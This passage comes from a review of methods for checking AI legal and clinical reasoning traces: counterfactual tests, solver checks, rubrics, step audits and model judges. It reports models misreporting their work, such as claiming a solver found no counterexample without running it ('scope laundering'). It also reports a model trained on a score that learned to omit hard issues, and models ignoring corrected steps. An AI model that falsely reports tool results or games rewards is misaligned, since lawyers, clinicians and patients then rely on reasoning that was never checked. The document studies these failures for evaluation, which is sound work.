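| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 58.6% | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 31.0% | 36.7% | 30.0% |

A perfect model would score 100 percent in both "differ" columns, and random guessing would score about 50. Most of the results are no better than chance. Even Gemma's 66.7 percent on SCOTUS could be luck, with only 30 cases.

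In the main ECHR sample, Qwen3-8B was right about Article 8 in 88.9 percent of the cases it answered. If it had been that accurate about both articles in the new sample, its verdict would have changed between the articles at least 78 percent of the time, because the verdict stays the same only when exactly one of the two answers is wrong. It changed 48 percent of the time. The model seems to have leaned towards one verdict for a given set of facts, whichever article the question named.

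But an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the model ignored the article. The model might have considered Article 3 and wrongly decided that reading medical letters is degrading treatment. The trace would then be faithful but invalid. The test shows that at least one verdict was wrong, and an evaluator would have to read the reasoning to form a view of why.

On ContractNLI, the fairer test gives a more favourable picture. Three of the models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Legal-Δ-14B, a reproduction of a model trained for legal reasoning) had the same totals. The published percentages correspond to the following counts for each of them:

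| | Verdict changed | Verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts differ (12 agreements) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts are the same (18 agreements) | 5 | 13 |

The verdict changed in 67 percent of the agreements where it should have changed and in 28 percent of those where it should have stayed the same. The counts are small, but they suggest that the obligation in the question influenced these models, though not reliably.

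### Rewording the question

A model may also change its verdict in response to any difference in the prompt. To measure this, the researchers reworded the ECHR question without changing its meaning. Five models changed their verdicts in 13.8 to 23.3 percent of cases after the rewording, compared with 31.0 to 58.6 percent when the article changed. For each model, rewording changed verdicts less than half as often as changing the article did, so the article itself probably caused some of the verdict changes.

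The researchers also replaced the second article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. This changed the verdict in 10.0 to 51.7 percent of ECHR cases, which they treat as another measure of instability. For the two Qwen models, the placeholder changed more verdicts than the real article did. The placeholder test is harder to interpret than the rewording test, because "no violation" may be a sensible answer when the cited authority is meaningless. A model that answered this way would change its verdict in every case where it had previously found a violation, which should be about half of a balanced sample.

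Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that replacing one article with another changes the legal question as well as the authority, and that their checks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Their results also come from models well behind the current frontier. The largest model they tested, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict more often than any other on SCOTUS (76.7 percent) but was in the middle of the range on ECHR (40.0 percent), so size alone didn't make models respond reliably to a change in authority. In a separate test, the models' verdicts were also easy to manipulate by adding text to the case facts.

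### When the model settles on a verdict

If a model's legal reasoning were pure rationalisation, one might expect it to reach a verdict before finding an authority to support it. An evaluator can look for this in the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Applying the network's final step to those numbers early gives a rough idea of what the model would output at that point. This requires access to the model's internals, so a law firm couldn't do it with a hosted commercial model.

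Sadhu and colleagues took such a reading at the end of each sentence. For SCOTUS and ContractNLI, they compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" and counted a reading as confident if one probability was at least 1.5 times the other. For ECHR, where the verdict takes several tokens, they used a cruder method, sorting the 200 most likely next tokens using lists of words associated with each verdict. The model "commits" at the first sentence after which the reading never changes. If the readings for a five-sentence chain were unclear, no violation, violation, violation and violation, the model would have committed at the third sentence.

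No model committed to a conclusion before naming the authority in any of the comparisons. This counts against the simplest account of rationalisation, in which the authority comes last. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the model first names the authority as a formality and then decides mostly from the facts.

The finding is weaker than it appears, though. The question already contains the authority, the models usually restated it in their opening sentence, and the first reading comes at the end of that sentence. A model that had settled on an answer as soon as it processed the facts would still seem to have named the authority first. The researchers say their design can't rule this out. Even if the model did name the authority before deciding, the authority may not have affected the decision.

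The researchers also checked whether the model mentioned the authority again after committing. On the main ECHR comparison, six models did so in 20 to 70 percent of cases. A model can use an article without repeating its name, so a low figure doesn't show that it stopped considering the article. A stronger test would be to alter the model's internal representation of the article partway through its reasoning and check whether the verdict changes, but they haven't tried this.

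### Changing what the precedent decided

An auditor who wants to know whether a precedent mattered should change its outcome rather than its name. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for refund and insurance decisions. The structure is similar to that of a court case, since the model gets a written policy, a request and three past cases with their recorded decisions. The models were much newer than those in the authority-swap study.

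In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than 2 hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. When three similar past cases were marked "DENY," DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund all six times. When the researchers changed only those decisions to "APPROVE," it granted the refund all six times. One of its explanations referred to "similar past cases."

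That explanation seems faithful, at least on this point, because the past cases did drive the decision. Those cases are still a bad basis for a refund, since one involved a player banned for cheating and another involved 120 hours of play. The model followed recorded decisions that contradicted the policy. This trace would score well on a faithfulness test, and only a check of the precedents themselves would reveal the problem.

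In the study, changing the decisions recorded in past cases from "DENY" to "APPROVE" raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points in three models. The effect was large because the researchers had chosen requests that were close calls and the past cases were near-copies of the request. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 43 points to 9. A legal evaluator should also use close cases.

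The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower after it saw cases that deserved approval than after it saw cases that deserved denial. A request from someone who had played for 3 hours may look weak next to requests from three customers who had played for less than 2. Lawyers distinguish precedents in much the same way, so this could be good reasoning. But the drop was about as large for requests that human reviewers would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points). Yao and colleagues therefore doubt that the effect simply moves the model towards the right answer.

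An alternative that takes less work is to ask the model which source mattered most. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested this on 200 general questions with several documents each. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed each document in turn and measured the effect. The model chose correctly for only 26 percent of the questions.

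FACET, a 2026 test by Jambula, applies a similar idea to legal factors, the considerations that courts weigh under some legal tests. *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024) explains, for example, that courts weigh several factors to decide whether a use of copyrighted material is fair. According to Sadhu and colleagues, FACET changes the facts of American tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence, and checks whether the model then credits different factors for its answer. The model's explanation changed for moderately well-established factors but not for the most standard ones. If that result holds up, lawyers should be most careful when a model cites the most standard factors.

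### What a logic solver checks

All of these tests concern what influenced the answer. A lawyer may care more about whether the answer follows from the contract, which is a question of validity. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver determines whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. If the solver determines that no assignment makes the contract true and the conclusion false, the conclusion follows from the contract.

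Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, applied the solver Z3 to agreements from ContractNLI. Each problem has a premise P, taken from the contract, and a hypothesis H about what the contract provides. There are three possible labels:

- Entailment: P and not-H can't both be true.
- Contradiction: P and H can't both be true.
- Neutral: neither of these holds.

In one of their examples, a contract allows the recipient of confidential information to use it only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The hypothesis is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Write U(x) for "the recipient may use the information for purpose x," D(x) for "the information was disclosed for x" and S(x) for "the agreement states x." A simple translation is then:

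P: ∀x (U(x) → D(x))

H: ∀x (U(x) → S(x))

The solver looks for a case where P is true and H is false, and easily finds one. Suppose the parties agreed by phone that the information was for planning a joint bid, and the written agreement never mentions the bid. The recipient may then use the information for a purpose that the agreement doesn't state. P and H can also both be true, so the label is neutral. Adding the assumption that the agreement states every purpose of disclosure, ∀x (D(x) → S(x)), changes the label to entailment.

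The solver's logic is dependable, but the translation may not be. Wang and colleagues had language models translate each contract and hypothesis, then compared three ways of obtaining the label: the model answered directly, the model reasoned over the formal translation, or the researchers ran the translation through Z3. The table gives each approach's accuracy against labels the researchers had assigned under the strict definitions above. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48 percent.

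| Model | Direct answer | Model's own formal reasoning | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Formal structure improved accuracy for only three of the five models, although Wang and colleagues say that it improves accuracy. When the models answered directly, their most common error was to treat a neutral hypothesis as entailed, as if they had filled in a missing assumption. With Z3, all five models more often made the reverse error, treating an entailed hypothesis as neutral.

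Z3's scores were low partly because of broken programs. Even after three repair attempts, 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's outputs and 28.7 percent of Llama's were unusable, compared with 6.1 percent of GPT-OSS's. Excluding the unusable outputs would raise GPT-OSS's Z3 accuracy from 60.3 to about 64 percent, nearly the same as its accuracy when it did the formal reasoning itself. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, so its remaining errors came mostly from translations that got the meaning wrong.

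Some translations added legal rules that weren't in the contract. For a clause requiring the parties to return materials on request, one model added duties that continued after the agreement ended. A solver treats such additions as true, so it may derive a conclusion the contract doesn't support. *Closing the Loop* mentions a safeguard that has worked outside law, in which models translate the same text several times and a solver checks that the versions are equivalent. This would catch random mistakes, but not a mistake that all the translations share.

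### Scope laundering

In the second approach, the prompt told the model to run the solver on its formal translation and report the label. Often the model reported "entailment" or "contradiction" without running anything, and Z3 returned "neutral" when the researchers ran the translation through it. They call this scope laundering, because an informal guess looks like the output of a formal proof.

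In the example about the purpose of disclosure, the model might translate the contract correctly and then write that the solver had found no counterexample, so the hypothesis was entailed. Running the formulas in the solver would produce a counterexample, such as the joint bid, but a lawyer reading the model's answer would see neat formulas and a definite result.

Every model did this, at rates ranging from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent without the translations that wouldn't run. The opposite failure was much rarer, at 0.7 to 4.4 percent. In those cases, the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction that the model missed.

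A laundered answer can still be right. Claude's own formal reasoning was more accurate than running its translations through Z3, so in some cases it must have reached the right label from a translation that didn't support it. It may have read the contract correctly but translated it badly. A lawyer who relies on those formulas in a similar case could reach the wrong conclusion.

This problem is easier to fix than most others with model-written reasoning. The software around the model can run the solver itself, record the formulas and the result in the action log, and show the lawyer that result instead of the model's report. The displayed label then depends on the formulas, so an auditor can rerun them to get the same label and concentrate on whether they match the contract.

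### Sound readings that strict logic rejects

Many conclusions that a lawyer would accept aren't strict entailments, because contracts rely on unwritten assumptions. For example, lawyers generally read a contractual duty as excluding illegal conduct, but a solver can't apply this assumption unless someone adds it.

When Wang and colleagues relabelled ContractNLI under the strict definitions, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to neutral. They report relabelling 400 examples, but their totals add up to 500, so the proportion that changed is uncertain. One contract covered all information "regardless of the way or form" in which it was disclosed. The hypothesis that confidential information may include things said aloud became neutral because the contract doesn't state that speaking is a way of disclosing information, though few lawyers would hesitate to infer it.

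The strict standard is also hard to apply consistently. The two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between entailment and neutral. One of the paper's examples of a contradiction seems to need an unstated assumption. The contract requires the recipient to return tangible information and confirm the destruction of electronic copies, and the hypothesis is that the recipient may keep some information afterwards. But information an employee remembers is neither tangible nor electronic, so the two don't strictly conflict.

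A tool that enforced strict entailment would therefore flag many sound readings as unsupported, and lawyers would probably learn to ignore its warnings. Wang and colleagues propose instead using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, which the lawyer could then accept or reject. In the earlier example, she could read the agreement to check whether it states every purpose for which the information was disclosed, and her answer would become part of the record.

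This would also help with completeness, because models often leave out grounds that a decision requires. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasoning about policies, contracts and regulations with lists of the required grounds, and found that an average of 40.2 percent of correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. In one example, a model rejects a claim because the claimant missed a deadline, but overlooks that the deadline was waived. The rejection is correct, but the valid reason is that the policy doesn't cover the loss.

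### Where solvers and programs work better

Formal checks are easier when the law is already close to a calculation. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) translates financial statutes and the facts of a case into logic that a solver can check. If the statutes are consistent with one another but together contradict the facts, the solver has found a violation.

Tax forms are easier still. In Han, Takashima and colleagues' *Law And Order* (2026), a language model uses the official instructions to write a small function for each box on a form. The software runs the functions on sample tax returns, compares every box with the expected value and has the model rewrite any function that produces a wrong value. Checking each box matters because two errors can cancel out in the total, as the missing diabetes point and the extra age point did in the stroke-risk example.

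The researchers then tested the finished program on 51 unseen returns written by accountants. With GPT-6, it calculated every return correctly. Without a program, the best model got 66 percent right, even with web search. The repair method may matter less than having a program. A simpler method, in which the model revised its code after receiving the results, also reached 100 percent with GPT-6 and did better than the new method with Claude Opus 5.5 (95 percent against 85).

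Han and colleagues point out that a perfect score on 51 returns doesn't prove that the program follows the tax code for every taxpayer. One function lowers a deduction limit for people with incomes over $500,000. A mistake in that function could have gone unnoticed if none of the sample returns had involved an income that high.

People can also limit translation errors by formalising the statute once and checking it carefully, so that the model translates only the facts of each case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) includes a version of this approach, using statutes that people had already put into logical form. This approach suits rules that apply to thousands of similar cases, which justify the initial work.

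A solver would be much less useful in the prisoner's case. Article 8 allows the state to interfere with someone's correspondence if this is "necessary in a democratic society," and no formula settles whether opening medical letters was necessary. A solver could check what follows once a judge has decided it wasn't necessary, but the parties would mostly be arguing about that decision.

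## Checking whether the steps are right

Software can check a tax calculation box by box, but most legal and clinical reasoning follows no formula, so someone has to compare the steps with the law, the guideline or the patient's chart. To check validity this way, the evaluator has to decide which steps a good trace should contain and how much each mistake matters.

### When specialists read the explanations

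The most direct method is to have specialists read what the model wrote. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how scientists use reasoning models, cites a result of this kind, in which a medical model was 95 percent accurate but 68 percent of its logic was clinically incorrect.

The survey doesn't mention that specialists read the models' explanations for only ten patients. The figures come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The researchers collected 160 patient records at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, and tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The specialists rated the explanations as correct, slightly flawed or seriously flawed.

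GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten of the ten patients correctly in each of four set-ups, but the specialists rated only two to four of its explanations as correct. Gemini diagnosed six to ten correctly, and the specialists rated one to four of its explanations as correct. Averaged over both models and all set-ups, about 70 percent of the explanations had some flaw, so the 68 percent figure probably includes minor flaws. About half of Gemini's explanations had major flaws.

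The accuracy figure is also less impressive than it sounds. In the full set of records, 85 percent of the patients had the disease, so a program that diagnosed everyone with it would have been right 85 percent of the time.

Maharana and colleagues found that two models, both now old, often gave a correct diagnosis with an explanation that specialists faulted. They conclude that the models use incorrect reasoning to arrive at correct answers, but the ratings can't establish this because they don't show whether the diagnoses came from the explanations. A hospital would need many more patients to estimate how often correct diagnoses come with faulted explanations. It would also need more specific ratings, because "minor flaw" doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

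### A court judgment as the answer key

A rubric, a list of separate criteria for scoring a trace, can identify the faulty step. Writing one for every case takes a lot of expert time. Lee, On and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this work in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* by using existing court judgments.

The LEGIT dataset contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts, including 300 for testing. A language model extracted the facts from each judgment and arranged the disputed issues in a tree. The researchers inspected the 300 test cases and corrected the errors by hand.

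In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer after a death. Their demand for payment is at the top of the tree. The issue below it is whether the policy covered the death, which depends on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Choking might be an external cause, unlike an existing illness. For each issue, the tree records the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion.

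The model being tested sees the facts and the plaintiff's demand, and has to predict the court's order. A second model then acts as judge. It checks whether the response covers each issue in the tree and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. If the tree has N issues below the top one, the score out of 10 is:

Score = 5 (if the order is right) + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues decided correctly / N)

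Suppose a case has six issues. The table compares three possible responses.

| Response | Order | Issues covered | Issues decided correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 3 | 2 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| B | Wrong | 6 | 5 | 0 + 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |
| C | Right | 0 | 0 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |

Response A gets 7 out of 10 although it missed half the issues, and response C scores higher than response B despite containing no useful reasoning. Lee and colleagues give half the points for the order because predicting it is the basic task. That weighting is sensible for a prediction contest, but a lawyer preparing a case would probably prefer response B, since correcting one mistake is easier than finding three missing issues. Anyone using LEGIT to assess reasoning should report the three parts of the score separately.

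Correctly predicting the order is also weak evidence that a model's reasoning is right. The court dismissed the insurance claim, and a claim like this fails if any one of the three conditions isn't met. A model could wrongly decide that the death wasn't sudden, overlook the real dispute about its cause, and still predict the dismissal.

### What the models got wrong

The best of the 12 models, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. The result is from 2025, and the other models included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it does not measure what current models can do.

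Lee and colleagues describe two types of error. In a decomposition error, the model doesn't break an issue into the narrower questions that decide it. In the insurance case, a small model called EXAONE-3.5-7.8B never listed the three conditions and analysed irrelevant points. In a deduction error, the model finds the right question but answers it wrongly. For example, o3 relied on a paramedic's report and concluded that the person had choked to death. Models were much less likely to decide the broader issue correctly after either type of error.

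A reader can catch a deduction error by comparing the step with the facts. A decomposition error is harder to notice, because a trace can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true.

Training can make omissions more common. When Lee and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-3-4B with the LEGIT score as its reward, it decided more issues correctly but covered fewer of them. They suggest that deciding a narrow issue wrongly harms the broader conclusion more than omitting it, so the model may have learned to avoid doubtful issues. A client whose lawyer used such a model might get a memo with fewer mistakes but no mention of the hardest questions in her case. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents raised its score by about 0.4 points and improved all three parts of the score.

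### Whether lawyers and model judges agree on the score

Two groups of licensed Korean lawyers scored responses to 44 of the test cases. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement between the lawyers and the strongest model judges, from OpenAI and Google, ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Researchers usually want at least 0.67, so some of these judges fell short. Gemma-3-12B reached 0.53 and the 4-billion-parameter version only 0.20.

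The lawyers' agreement suggests that the criteria are clear. But the figures compare total scores, so two raters could credit different issues and still appear to agree.

Lee and colleagues compared one model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the lawyers in detail. It credited too many issues, both as covered and as correct, and tended to accept a legal concept that was only similar to the one in the judgment. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave GPT-4.1 the 5.71 score, so lawyers might have scored it lower.

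LEGIT has two other limits that matter to practising lawyers. A judgment records only the issues that came up in the case, so a response gets no credit for a good argument that both sides missed. The score also excludes citations. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court decisions cited for the same point of law, so a citation that differs from the judgment's may still be right, and checking each citation was impractical because Korean judgments aren't freely available. A response with an invented precedent could therefore score 10, although a lawyer who filed it in an American court could be fined.

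### Required and prohibited steps

A rubric can also cover the action log, as it does in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 16 AI agents on questions about hospital patients, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

To answer, the agent searches the patient's de-identified records, reads the relevant guidelines and runs any calculations it needs. It then writes a report with one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate because data are missing, or indeterminate because the evidence is medically ambiguous. The benchmark has 25 kinds of question with 30 patients each, or 750 cases in total.

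For each kind of question, clinicians wrote a rubric of four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited ones, each with a weight of 1 or 2. One prohibited step is treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. In the kidney question, this could shift the 48-hour window and change which blood tests count. A model judge grades the report together with the log, and credits a reported step only if the log confirms it. The largest developers withhold their models' raw chain of thought, but the judge doesn't need it, so a hospital could still use this method.

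The process score for a case is:

Process score = (weight of required steps done − weight of prohibited steps taken) / total weight of required steps

Suppose the required steps have a total weight of 10. If an agent completes required steps worth 7 but takes a prohibited step worth 2, its process score is (7 − 2) / 10, or 0.5. A negative result counts as zero.

Chatrath and colleagues also report "defect-free accuracy," the share of cases in which the verdict is correct and the agent took no prohibited step. The agent in this example would get no credit on that measure, even with a correct verdict. The table gives the results for six of the 16 systems.

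| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Drop (percentage points) | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 4.8 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 5.6 | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 8.3 | 70.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 8.8 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 5.7 | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 14.8 | 56.4% |

Excluding correct verdicts with prohibited steps lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 points across all 16 systems. About one in five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct verdicts contained a prohibited step. A hospital comparing only accuracy would see little difference between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two differ by almost 10 points once such verdicts are excluded.

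### A correct verdict with nothing behind it

In measuring defect-free accuracy, Chatrath and colleagues count only prohibited steps as process defects. An agent that skips a required check, as the partner in Leiske did, can therefore still be "defect-free."

One of their cases shows the difference. A patient with cirrhosis was in hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver failure, and had fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid can trigger the confusion, but the record contained no test of the fluid, so the correct verdict was that data were missing.

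Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite yes or no. Seven of them claimed that infection had been excluded, a step prohibited without a fluid test. GPT-5.6 Sol took no prohibited step and identified an important possible cause that nobody had investigated, but it still answered "no".

The three systems that gave the correct verdict (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus) completed none of the required steps, but they also took no prohibited ones. They therefore get full credit on defect-free accuracy and a process score of zero, which is why an evaluator needs both measures.

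Omissions were common throughout the benchmark. Depending on the system, the evidence cited in the reports supported 87 to 97 percent of their claims. But the reports covered only 60 to 84 percent of the required findings and cited only 41 to 70 percent of the applicable guidelines and policies. A physician who checked every claim in such a report would find few errors and could easily miss an applicable guideline that the report left out.

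The systems also gave a definite answer 21 to 55 percent of the time when the correct verdict was indeterminate. They made the opposite mistake, declining to answer when the record settled the question, in only 7 to 17 percent of cases. The hardest scenario on average involved CURB-65, a points score for pneumonia severity, with a mean accuracy of 37 percent. This casts doubt on whether an assistant can reliably add up a stroke-risk score from a real chart.

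The reference verdicts are less certain than a court's order. Three AI systems proposed them, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. When clinicians reviewed a sample, they agreed with 64 of the 70 verdicts that a majority of the systems had supported, but they saw the systems' reports instead of searching the records themselves. GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy and the smallest drop, also helped set the reference verdicts and judged the required and prohibited steps. Its narrow lead over Claude Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence that it performs better.

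### What clinical rubrics leave out

CliniCARE-Bench tests whether an agent investigated a record properly, which is only part of clinical reasoning. In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues divide clinical reasoning into six dimensions and conclude that no existing rubric or benchmark covers all six.

| Dimension | What a good response does | Coverage by existing instruments |
|---|---|---|
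| Problem representation | Summarizes the case by its clinically important features | Reasonable |
| Diagnosis and management | Weighs the possible diagnoses and treatments | Reasonable |
| Reasoning over time | Follows how the patient's condition changes across the record | Partial |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Is only as confident as the evidence allows | Limited |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Recognizes how different facts would change the conclusion | Limited |
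| Faithfulness | States the reasons the answer depended on | Weakest |

The first two dimensions have the best coverage partly because medical teachers have long had to assess them. Revised-IDEA, for example, scores how well a doctor's admission note summarizes the case, lists possible diagnoses and explains the choice between them. Such tools depend on a doctor's written reasons being a meaningful account of her thinking. An evaluator can use them to assess the quality of a language model's text, but can't assume that the text is a meaningful account of the model's reasoning.

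Jiang and colleagues single out TIMER-Eval as a test of reasoning over time. It tests whether a model keeps events in order and identifies trends in a long record, but not whether the model disregards an entry that a later one replaces. Suppose a man's chart lists diabetes, and two years later a clinician notes that the diagnosis was a mistake. An anticoagulation assistant could report both entries in the right order and still add a point for diabetes to his stroke risk score.

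Most tests of uncertainty use a restricted format. The Script Concordance Test measures how closely a respondent agrees with an expert panel on how much a new piece of information should change a doctor's belief in a diagnosis. In a 2025 study described by Jiang and colleagues, ten models answered 750 such questions and too often chose the most extreme changes. CliniCARE-Bench adds two indeterminate verdicts, one for missing evidence and one for evidence that experts could read in different ways.

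How a rubric combines its criteria also matters. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80 to 90 percent of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32 to 42 percent of the safety-critical ones. A plain average would hide this gap, so the reviewers recommend capping the total score of any response that fails a critical safety criterion.

LEGIT has no such cap. It gives every issue in a case the same weight, so a response can miss the decisive issue and make up the points on others. The CliniCARE process score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because no step weighs more than 2. Defect-free accuracy works more like a cap, since one prohibited step removes all credit, but it treats minor and serious violations alike.

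In their review, Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical study that tested whether a model's stated reasons caused its answer, and it used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive. One person screened the sources, and they didn't keep a complete search log. Xu and colleagues damaged or deleted written steps on medical questions, as did Basu and Chakraborty, so there are at least two such studies. But neither team tested reasoning about a long patient record, so the gap the review describes is real.

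### Rules that software can run

A model judge has to interpret free text and can misread it. If the reasoning model writes its steps in a fixed format, ordinary software can check some of them instead. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model based on Qwen2.5-7B to write this way. Each step has a name, such as "evaluate rule," and lists its inputs and outputs. The trace looks like computer code, but nobody runs it. A separate program audits the trace by searching it for violations.

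The approach was tested on medical calculations. The model reads a note about a patient and either applies a list of scoring rules or uses a formula. One audit rule requires the trace to contain one evaluation step for every scoring rule the model extracted.

CHA2DS2-VASc has eight scoring rules. If the model lists all eight but evaluates only seven because it skipped diabetes, the trace fails the audit. The audit would therefore catch one of the two errors in the flawed trace described earlier. It would miss the other, the extra point for a 58-year-old's age, because that step is present and only its result is wrong. It would also miss the diabetes error if the model left diabetes out of its initial list, since the trace would then have seven rules and seven evaluations. Software could catch that omission by comparing the list with the published table.

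The table gives the results of four audits on the trained model.

| Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy when the trace failed | Accuracy when it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| One data-extraction step per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rule results added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Arithmetic in the formula is exact | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

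Failing any of the first three audits was a useful warning, but passing gave little reassurance because more than half of the answers that passed were still wrong. The model was weak, the task was hard, and the audits checked only the form of the trace and its addition.

The fourth audit failed about half the traces and did not help predict wrong answers. The benchmark accepts answers within a set tolerance, but the audit requires exact arithmetic, so a trace with a small arithmetic error could fail the audit even if its final answer is acceptable. Evaluators should test which audits predict harmful errors before asking clinicians to respond to every failure.

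Leng and colleagues also give an example of a trace in which a correct final answer hides such flaws. The model uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips a second rule, and doesn't check the units for a third. Training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce all three errors.

Writing audit rules takes work for each task, so the researchers also tried a statistical method they call a typicality audit. It learns which sequences of step names are common and flags traces with unusual ones. On formula questions, the most typical third of the traces were 97 percent accurate and the least typical third 72 percent. On the scoring rules, the figures were 57 and 32 percent with the simplest version of the method.

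This method is riskier because a common sequence of steps can be wrong. When Leng and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the scoring rules, the more typical traces were less accurate, although the difference could have been due to chance. An assistant that skipped diabetes in every case would produce typical traces. A patient with an unusual condition might need unusual steps, and the audit could flag the one correct trace.

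The Claude result shows that a model can write in this format without special training if the prompt includes examples. So a hospital could try the method on a hosted model, though it would audit only the steps the model wrote in its answer.

### When the answer doesn't follow the steps

Checking the steps protects a patient only if the model's answer depends on those steps. Many products have the model fill in a checklist or rubric before it decides, on the assumption that if a professional corrects an entry, the decision will reflect the correction. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 12 open-weight models in *Breaking the Chain*.

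They chose tasks in which the intermediate steps fully determine the answer. In one, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements as true or false and adding up their points. The researchers changed some of the marks, left the student's answer unchanged, and asked the model for the grade again. Because the grade is a sum, each edited rubric has only one correct grade.

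They measured how often the model's answer matched its own steps, and how often it matched both its own and the edited steps. The table gives both figures for the largest model from each of two families.

| Task | Steps the model writes | Llama-3.1 70B: own steps | Llama-3.1 70B: own and edited | Qwen3-235B: own steps | Qwen3-235B: own and edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marked rubric | 70% | 64% | 83% | 70% |
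| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 81% | 59% | 45% | 10% |
| Checking statements about a table | Database query | 47% | 35% | 66% | 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | Value of each variable | 60% | 43% | 74% | 16% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap between the two figures of around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. A model's answer can therefore agree with its checklist without depending on it.

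A fairly innocent explanation for Qwen's result on program output is that the model could still see the original problem and work out the true result for itself. The same explanation applied to the tests that damaged clinical reasoning.

That explanation doesn't cover corrections. When a model's own steps were wrong, the researchers replaced them with the right ones, much as a physician would correct a checklist. The models generally followed these corrections less often than they followed edits that introduced errors. Some of this may be because the corrected cases were harder, since the model had already made a mistake in all of them. But these are also the cases in which a professional would most need the correction to work.

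None of the study's tasks was clinical or legal, most of the models were small, and the researchers turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. The result is a reason to test a product, but it doesn't establish that current products fail.

Stronger instructions helped only a little, but training models to follow edited steps helped considerably more. The problem largely disappeared when an external tool calculated the answer from the steps. Running the logic solver outside the model prevents scope laundering in the same way.

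The anticoagulation assistant could work the same way. If a physician adds her patient's diabetes after seeing that the checklist omits it, the software should recalculate the stroke-risk score and apply the treatment threshold, without asking the model for a new recommendation. The recommendation would then depend on the checklist by design. The physician would still have to compare the checklist with the chart, because the software would include any wrong entries in the score.

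## How far model judges can be trusted and how to report their results

Experts can't read every trace in a large audit. CliniCARE-Bench produced 12,000 reports, and a clinician who spent ten minutes on each would need 2,000 hours. Evaluators therefore leave most of the scoring to a model judge and ask experts to check a sample of its verdicts.

A judge that passes bad traces makes the audited product look safer than it is, and one that flags good traces makes it look less safe. An auditor can correct for both kinds of error, but only after measuring how often each occurs.

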